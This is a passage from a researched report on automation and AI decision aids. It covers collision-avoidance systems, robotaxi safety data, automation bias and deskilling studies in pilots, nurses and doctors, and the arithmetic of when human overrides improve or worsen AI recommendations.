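TCAS also didn't revise its instructions. They were based on the assumption that both crews would obey, and when the airliner descended instead, the software's conditions for reversing them weren't met. Engineers later changed those conditions. TCAS also has limits near the ground. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, DC, killing 67 people. TCAS had alerted the airliner's crew to the traffic but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because its designers had disabled such instructions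 below about 1,000 feet, where a sudden maneuver can itself be dangerous.

On most airliners a pilot still has to carry out the maneuver, but in 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that takes control to avoid hitting the ground. It continually compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by about the last safe moment, it rolls the wings level, climbs and then returns control. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns, and a system that needed their approval would then be useless. Because the F-16 system acts so late, it seldom interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

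### Robotaxis

City streets are much less orderly than the sky, so robotaxis are a harder test. The largest US operator, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a person at the wheel by June 2026. Waymo calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes with injuries, while its cars had about 180. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the figures were about 58 and 3.

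These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study points the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities.

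The size of the advantage depends on which crashes one counts. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the IIHS results by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with injuries in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because minor crashes are far more common than crashes with injuries. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate to match the streets its cars use most, which raises that rate if those streets are more dangerous than average.

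The comparison favors Waymo's driverless cars in some ways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that during the IIHS study the cars didn't use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and that a car with nobody in it has fewer people to injure. Quartz (2026) points out that they also drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. 271 million miles is too few to compare deaths, since American drivers average only about three deaths over that distance. None of this seems enough to account for the 82% gap in crashes with injuries.

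Crash rates don't measure other kinds of error. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some of the cars' problems persisted after software fixes. A rising number of crashes may also only reflect a growing fleet. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while the rate per mile fell.

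People still help driverless cars by supplying context when the car can wait for it. When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked street, it can send a question to a remote worker, who views the camera images and answers or suggests a route. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. It also handles dangers that leave no time to ask. People would be poorly suited to watching for collisions because their attention fades during long monitoring.

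The arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for a person to confirm. The requests piled up, and cars stopped in intersections and blocked traffic. A stationary car is usually safe for its passengers but may block a fire engine.

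Pulling over can also be the wrong move. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a rival company. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The car carried out a standard safe action correctly, but the action was based on a false description of the crash.

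### Where real-time reassessment has worked

The successful systems mostly deal with a narrow hazard, sense it directly, get fast feedback and have a known safe action. The table compares them with three tasks that machines haven't taken over.

| Task | Narrow hazard | Direct sensing | Fast feedback | Known safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | Yes | Yes, about once a second | Seconds | Climb or descend, except near the ground |
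| Avoiding the ground in a jet | Yes | The jet's position, against a stored map | Seconds | Level the wings and climb |
| City driving | No, but on mapped roads | Yes | Seconds | Usually brake or stop |
| Warning of flashover | Yes | Only until the detectors fail | About a minute, unless water changes the outcome | Withdraw, unless someone needs rescue |
| Detecting sepsis | No, it has many causes | Partly, through tests that take time | Hours, and treatment blurs it | None that suits every patient |
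| Replacing a second pilot | No | Partly | Often none, because emergencies are rare | Land, which may be hours away |

City driving only partly fits the pattern. A robotaxi has to deal with cyclists, roadworks and children as well as other cars, so automation may not require a narrow range of hazards if the machine has enough practice and can nearly always slow down. This is a reason to be cautious about declaring a task too varied to automate.

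Aviation has been much slower to remove a pilot than to automate collision warnings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied long flights on which one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rested. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency decided in June 2025 that the idea needed more research and new technology before it could go ahead. EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, a level of safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated".

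Most of EASA's reasons concern the pilot who remains at the controls. That pilot might fall ill without anyone noticing, get drowsy or need the toilet, and a colleague woken in an emergency would be groggy. Only the loss of cross-checks, in which each pilot catches the other's mistakes, is about judgment. So the study shows the limits of one person at least as much as the limits of automation.

EASA found that nobody could show flying with one pilot at the controls to be as safe as flying with two, though it did not find it to be less safe. Part of the difficulty is that airliners with two pilots crash so rarely that a trial could run for years without producing a meaningful difference, whereas human drivers injure people often enough that Waymo could compare itself with about a thousand expected crashes. EASA therefore wants the benefit of new cockpit technology to be proven on flights that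 still have two pilots.

A flashover alarm at the burning house is the best candidate for automatic action, but only once all the residents are out. Even with a better heat detector, withdrawal is not known to be safe while the tenant may still be upstairs.

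## How AI advice changes the judgment of the person who receives it

When a tenant may still be inside a burning building, software can at most advise a withdrawal, and the department relies on the commander to catch its mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong at 10 fires in 100 and a commander working alone is wrong at 20. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at only 2 fires in 100. But a commander who has seen the software's advice no longer judges independently. If commanders follow wrong advice 65% of the time, as students did in one well-known experiment, they fail to correct the software at 6 or 7 fires in 100, more than three times as many.

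### Hard cases and less practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation affects the people who run industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, often because they think operators are unreliable. Operators do the remaining tasks and must take over when the automatic system fails. Something is usually wrong with the plant by then, so they need more skill than usual, but they have had less practice than they would have had before automation.

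Skills fade when people don't use them. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. A former expert who has only watched screens for years may be a novice again, and can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. On manually run plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone who has to take over suddenly can't do.

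When people watch for faults on a display where very little happens, even the highly motivated can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. And if a company installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging its decisions.

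Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day had learned their skills on manual plants, and that later generations would lack those skills. A fire service that adopted forecasting software now would likewise start with officers who had learned to read smoke without it, so its early results might look better than its later ones.

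Bainbridge's paper is an argument supported by scattered studies, and it mostly concerns machines that control a process, whereas a commander who receives advice still gives the orders and so gets some practice. The skill most at risk is the judgment needed to reject the advice. Bainbridge also supported some automation. She thought a plant should shut itself down if that is simple and cheap, and that failures lasting only seconds need an automatic response.

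### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how an imperfect aid affects people's attention. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

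Eighty students flew simple simulated flights, keeping a target centered with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid was not perfect but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and gave a false instruction for six others.

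*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions. Skitka's fuller report for NASA, *Automation*, also gives the totals, which are more favorable to the aid.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
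|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, of 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | None given |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong, so the students did better with it overall. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed at about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, there would have been no net benefit. This comparison counts every error equally, which is fair for a laboratory game but not for a cockpit, where missing an engine fire is far worse than missing a radio call.

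The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still followed it when it was wrong, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain their errors. Those who said they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots did much the same with a more serious decision. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a cockpit display announced an engine fire that didn't exist. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all of them still shut down an engine, and said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The researchers also found that pilots tended to "remember" seeing confirming cues that had not been there. A commander who sincerely says at a debrief that they checked the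 software's warning may therefore be mistaken.

Some people who make commission errors never look at the contradicting information, some see it and discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. A reminder to check the gauges can help the people who didn't look, but it does much less for those who looked and still believed the aid.

### A poor route past the storms

Advice can also change which options a person examines. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. All of them could sketch routes on a map while a computer worked out the time and fuel. Ten had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the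 computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened.

In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The program suggested a route between two severe storms that might grow and merge, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who only sketched routes chose this one, as did three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who saw it automatically. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be luck. The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative.

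Nine of the ten who saw the automatic suggestion worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who only sketched, so they hadn't simply obeyed the computer. Several of those who saw the suggestion plotted the better route, to the west, but rejected it because the display showed moderate turbulence near the end. They chose the suggested route instead, without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

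A simpler case suggests why the other pilots had doubts. The computer's route cut fairly close to a storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions took it. Only two of the ten sketchers chose that route, and six stayed farther north. To draw a route leg by leg, the sketchers had to zoom in at a waypoint where they could see how near the next leg came to the storm, and some began to wonder aloud whether the forecast was right. Most pilots with a finished route glanced at the national map and saw that the route cleared the storm. All these routes were reasonable, but drawing a route had prompted sketchers to doubt the forecast, and pilots who received a suggestion didn't need to draw one. Layton and colleagues concede that they had not foreseen this effect.

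In another case, the computer's suggestions clearly helped. A storm had tailwinds to its north and headwinds to its south, and 19 of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketchers never looked at the wind display. Pilots without suggestions could choose badly even at San Antonio, where one flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed.

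### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested the effect of good and bad advice on a much larger group. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, and gave each of them ten historical intensive-care cases to assess. Their own account, AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), describes four displays:

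- the patient's data with no AI
- the data with a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- the data with AI annotations that highlighted relevant readings
- the data with both the prediction and the annotations

All four included vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and they did well if they gave higher ratings to the patients who went on to have an emergency than to those who didn't.

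Participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose that nurses working without AI give emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline would close it, so the ratings would no longer distinguish emergencies from other cases. A 120% decline would make the gap minus 0.6, meaning that the nurses would be more concerned, on average, about the patients who were not emergencies.

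The worst predictions therefore wiped out a skill that people had shown without them. An average can hide this. If every prediction on a ward were either very helpful or very misleading, with effects in the middle of the ranges above, the average would still show a benefit as long as fewer than about 36% of the predictions were misleading. The experiment doesn't show how often misleading predictions occur on a real ward, and a hospital would need to know that before deciding whether the tool was worth having.

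Adding annotations to the AI's prediction made no significant difference, even where the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and harming when it was wrong.

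The nurses and the algorithm had seemed to complement each other, since the algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy. Ideally, nurses would rely on their own judgment in those cases and on the algorithm where it was stronger. But they would have to tell these cases apart, and the participants didn't reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong. They misjudged patients they would have assessed correctly on their own. The prediction seems to have changed how they thought about the same data. Morey and colleagues say the participants hadn't stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

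This also limits what a department can infer from studies in which experts and algorithms work separately. In the earlier X-ray comparison, the radiologists who saw no collapsed lung where algorithms falsely reported one had not seen the algorithms' answers. They might have found it harder to disagree if they had.

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how effectively qualified staff resist bad predictions. The participants also judged the patients from a screen, whereas a nurse on a ward can often go and look at the patient. But a similar pattern appeared when Kücking and colleagues asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI advice raised the odds of a right answer about tenfold, while wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate.

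### Losing track of the situation

A nurse given a misleading prediction still has all the patient's data, but when a system also makes the decisions, the person may lose track of what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), in which people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, those who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the elements of the situation well enough but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to switching from working on a problem to watching a machine work on it.

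A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined whether such losses grow as a system takes over more of the task. More automation correlated with better performance while the system worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when people had to take over after a failure (−0.34) and with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Only five of the 11 experiments that measured awareness found a loss, while four found no effect and two found a gain.

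The trade-off was steepest when a system chose the action instead of only analyzing information. In experiments with such systems, the correlations were 0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 after it failed. This fits Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to automate analysis more freely than choice, but the −0.90 figure comes from only two experiments, which is weak support for a general rule.

Most of the 18 experiments also used students, nearly all of them novices at the task. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they consider essentially unpredictable. Their objection is fair when applied to a precise rule about how much to automate, but it gives a fire service no reason to assume that its own officers would be immune.

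### Detection rates after exposure to AI

Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills they no longer used. The most discussed recent evidence is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four centers in Poland. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

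The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One explanation is that doctors who get used to a marker on the screen search less carefully without it.

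A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may simply have been busier. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors had lost their skill in three months.

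The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the 28.4% from before they had it. If they had lost only the ability to work unaided, their results with the software should have been at least as good as before. The software may have failed to make up for a real loss of skill, but later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, or their doctors may have had less time. A better test would randomly give the software to some doctors and not others for several months, then compare how well both groups work without it.

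Even if the drop is real, the cause may be a lapse in attention that ends when doctors know no marker will appear. That would be much easier to fix than a lost ability, which takes practice to rebuild.

Some safety practitioners expect similar losses elsewhere. In Occupational Health & Safety's *The Hidden Safety Risk of AI* (2026), the consultant Shawn Galloway argues that AI may help a workplace prevent incidents while its people get worse at recovering from those that still happen. Galloway offers this as a warning, without measurements. British fire commanders already get too little routine practice, and software that took over some of their remaining judgments would leave them with even less.

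### Experience, training and warnings

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Bad advice therefore still misled the most experienced radiologists on many images they could have read correctly.

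Experience can also be a disadvantage. In one study, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation hadn't flagged. Morey and colleagues conclude that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

Simple warnings do little. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, alone or in pairs, with the same kind of imperfect aid. Telling them that they must verify its instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or having a second person watch the same screen. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 of the 6 false instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events, probably because people can check a false instruction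 but have no cue to look when an instruction is missing.

Mosier and colleagues tried making pilots accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable, however, double-checked more and made fewer errors. This may only mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case making other pilots feel accountable wouldn't necessarily change what they do.

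Language models often give advice with a fluent explanation, and a paragraph of plausible reasoning takes longer to check than a number. A commander at a fire has little time to check either. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) cites reviews that identify complex tasks, mental load and the effort of checking as the main influences on overreliance in health care.

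*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The errors lowered scores despite the training, but because every doctor had received it, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

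The model in that trial, GPT-4o, is now old, and current models make fewer mistakes. That should improve the average result, but it also gives people fewer chances to learn to recognize mistakes, as Bainbridge would have expected.

People are also poor judges of whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial by the evaluator METR, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown itself is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason not to rely on officers' impressions when deciding whether an aid works.

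### Advice that helped

Some software has helped people without an obvious loss of judgment. *AI Is Quietly Transforming Nursing* reports that nurses and physicians using one system ventilated patients properly 94% to 95% of the time, up from between 55% and 80%. The article adds that most of the studies in the review it covers were of questionable quality. Software can also remind people to follow the agreed standard for ventilation, but there is often no such standard for deciding whether to enter a burning house.

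AI can also find facts and leave the interpretation to people. A Stanford Medicine chatbot answers questions about a patient's records. Scientific American reports one physician's account that it found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a definitive diagnosis. This is only an anecdote. Still, the doctors could read the original entry, while nurses in the Ohio State experiment had no comparable way to check a bare percentage.

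The best evidence comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study of 39,849 patient visits at 15 primary-care clinics in Nairobi. A language model read clinicians' notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for possible errors that the clinician had to review. The clinicians therefore recorded their own judgment before they saw the model's response. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

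These clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. During the study, the share of visits in which their first notes triggered a red signal fell from about 45% to 35%, whereas one would expect a rise if they had stopped thinking for themselves. But the clinic company ran the study with OpenAI, which made the underlying model, and the study found no significant difference in how many patients later reported feeling better. The clinicians may also have learned partly to write notes that avoided red signals. Testing them again without the tool would show how much their own judgment had improved.

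## When human overrides improve on the AI and when they make it worse

An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommends, and it can make the outcome better or worse. The Nairobi clinicians did better with a language model than their colleagues did without it, but the study had no group of visits in which the model decided alone. We therefore can't tell from it whether the clinicians improved on the model's advice or lost some of its benefit.

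### The break-even ratio

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right alone. Let *h* be the chance that a person corrects it when it is wrong, and *f* the chance that the person spoils its answer when it is right. The pair gets a case right if the AI is right and the person leaves the answer alone, or if the AI is wrong and the person corrects it:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

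Subtracting *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*h* − *af*, which is positive only if

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct AI answers for each wrong one. If that number is nine, the person must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one.

The table shows one reviewer working through 1,000 cases with four different systems. The reviewer always corrects half of the AI's errors (*h* = 0.5) and changes one in 20 of its correct answers to wrong ones (*f* = 0.05), so *h*/*f* is 10.

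| AI accuracy | Ratio needed | AI alone, correct | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Pair, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 600 | 200 | 30 | 770 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 800 | 100 | 40 | 860 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 900 | 50 | 45 | 905 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 980 | 10 | 49 | 941 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but adds 170 correct answers in the first and removes 39 in the last. Review breaks even when the AI is about 91% accurate. The combined score of the reviewer and the AI keeps rising down the table, so nobody could tell from that score alone that review had begun to do harm.

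In practice *h* and *f* would probably change as the AI improved. Its remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower *h*. People may also trust it more and override fewer of its correct answers, but perhaps still too many. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* draws on experiments in which volunteers used a model to predict whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. Volunteers told that the model was 60% accurate agreed with it about 75% of the time, and those told it was 95% accurate agreed about 82% of the time. If a model were 95% accurate, people who disagreed with it in 18 cases out of 100 would override at least 13 correct answers.

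The same paper includes a simple model of a clinician who follows the AI in a fixed share of cases, regardless of whether its answers look suspicious, and otherwise uses their own judgment, which is right with probability *p*. An override corrects a wrong answer with probability *p* and spoils a right one with probability 1 − *p*, so *h*/*f* equals *p*/(1 − *p*). That exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*) only if *p* exceeds *a*. Someone who overrides indiscriminately therefore has to be more accurate than the AI to improve on it. A less accurate person can improve on the AI only by knowing when to override it, for example by recognizing a real broken-leg case.

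### Errors of unequal cost

The table counts every mistake equally. If an AI error that nobody corrects costs *L* and a correct answer that somebody spoils costs *M*, the condition becomes

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × *M*/*L*

In the table's last row, the reviewer corrects 10 errors and spoils 49 correct answers, so the review is worthwhile if the errors corrected are on average more than 4.9 times as bad as the ones added. That would easily be true if, as in the earlier broken-leg example, each correction got a crew off a failing floor and each spoiled answer only pulled a crew out of an empty building.

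By the same arithmetic, letting a commander cancel automatic evacuation signals is hard to justify. Canceling a false signal only spares the crew an interruption, while canceling a justified one leaves them on a failing floor. If 90% of signals are justified and canceling a justified one is 10 times as bad as letting a false one stand, overrides help only when the share of false signals canceled is more than 90 times the share of justified ones canceled. A commander who cancels half of the false signals would have to cancel fewer than one in 180 of the justified ones. Once all the residents are out, a department might therefore want commanders to overrule the software when it rates a floor as safe, but not when it signals a withdrawal.

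### Experiments that tested both alone

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

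The average combines two opposite results: the combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the results reflect people choosing whether to override the AI.

Two tasks from one research team show the difference well, because the AI was 73% accurate at both.

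| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the ratio needed was the same, 2.7. People easily exceeded it on the bird task. To reach 90% accuracy, they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors and changed no more than 14% of its right answers to wrong ones. They did not reach the ratio on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This seems plausible, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether the AI is wrong.

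The comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the human-AI combinations, because the researchers identified the better one after seeing the scores. In a small experiment, the winner may have been partly lucky, and a manager choosing in advance wouldn't know which would win. But this unfairness can't explain the whole pattern, because it also applies to the experiments where people were stronger, and the combinations still came out ahead in those.

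Newer AI hasn't removed the loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by October 26, 2026. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each step. The researchers also concede that the experiments that tested AI alone may differ from the rest.

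Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. In the other 91%, experimenters could test whether AI helped people but not whether people improved on the AI's results.

Dividing a task between a person and an AI may work better than having the person review the AI's output. In the 2026 data, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Only three experiments in the earlier analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone could have been due to chance. The 2026 result is also exploratory, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways, such as using tasks that are easy to divide.

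### Doctors against models on written cases

In a randomized trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with their usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with the usual sources, so the doctors who could consult it apparently didn't use better answers that were available to them.

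Goh's team then tested decisions about treatment and care, where there is often no single right answer. This second trial, published in 2025, included 92 doctors. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it. This time the model alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so adding a doctor neither measurably improved nor worsened the results.

Neither trial tested overriding alone. The doctors asked the model whatever they liked, but when the model worked alone, the researchers gave it the whole case and a carefully written prompt. Some of the gap in the first trial may therefore come from the doctors' poor questions rather than from their rejecting good answers.

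Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays and found that, on average, the predictions didn't make their diagnoses more accurate, whereas the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each X-ray to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

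In trials with written cases, "AI alone" also overstates the AI's independence, because somebody has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and written down the answers. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested what happens without that step in a study of about 1,300 members of the British public, published in 2026. When the language models received the full text, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of the scenarios. When ordinary people played the patient and described the symptoms to the models themselves, those people named a relevant condition in fewer than 35%, no better than people without a model. Some left out important details. This again supports having a person at the scene who knows what to report, though not necessarily one who decides.

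Today's models are more accurate than GPT-4, so a doctor who wrongly overrides as many correct answers as before has fewer chances to make up for it by correcting the model's errors.

### Screeners who caught a faulty score

Real workers have sometimes done much better than the experiments suggest. When someone reports possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county added software that uses official records on everyone involved to score most cases from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory" label, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation.

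A programming fault then fed wrong values into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the software should have displayed for 11,802 reports and compared them with what the workers did.

The workers caught many scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators' decisions suggest that the workers chose well. Among the families they visited in this range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the rest.

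They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They sent investigators in 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label. They sent none in 43% of the cases that carried it by mistake, but also none in about 29% of the cases that deserved it. If the goal were to agree with the corrected label, *h*/*f* would be about 1.5, and the workers would improve on the displayed labels only if fewer than about 60% of those labels were right.

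That standard is too harsh for these workers. The county didn't expect them to follow every score, since a family might have had a visit the week before, and it had enough investigators for only about 45% of cases, both before and after it adopted the software. The corrected score is also only a prediction. Still, the calculation shows that proving a reviewer helps requires counting the correct answers the reviewer rejected as well as the errors the reviewer caught.

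De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still look up the original records, which were correct even when the software had misread them. A fire commander who sees only a danger score can't find a faulty sensor reading behind it. The workers had also learned the job before the software existed, an advantage that later recruits may lack, as Bainbridge warned. And the software's error was of the kind that a person can check most easily. If it had read the records correctly but weighed them badly, checking the records would not have revealed the mistake.

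Skill at overriding also differs between people doing the same job. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A court that took away every judge's discretion would make better decisions on average but lose the improvements made by that 10%. It could instead allow overrides only by judges with a good record of them, though a fire commander would take many years to build up a record long enough to assess.

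### Dispatchers and cardiac arrest

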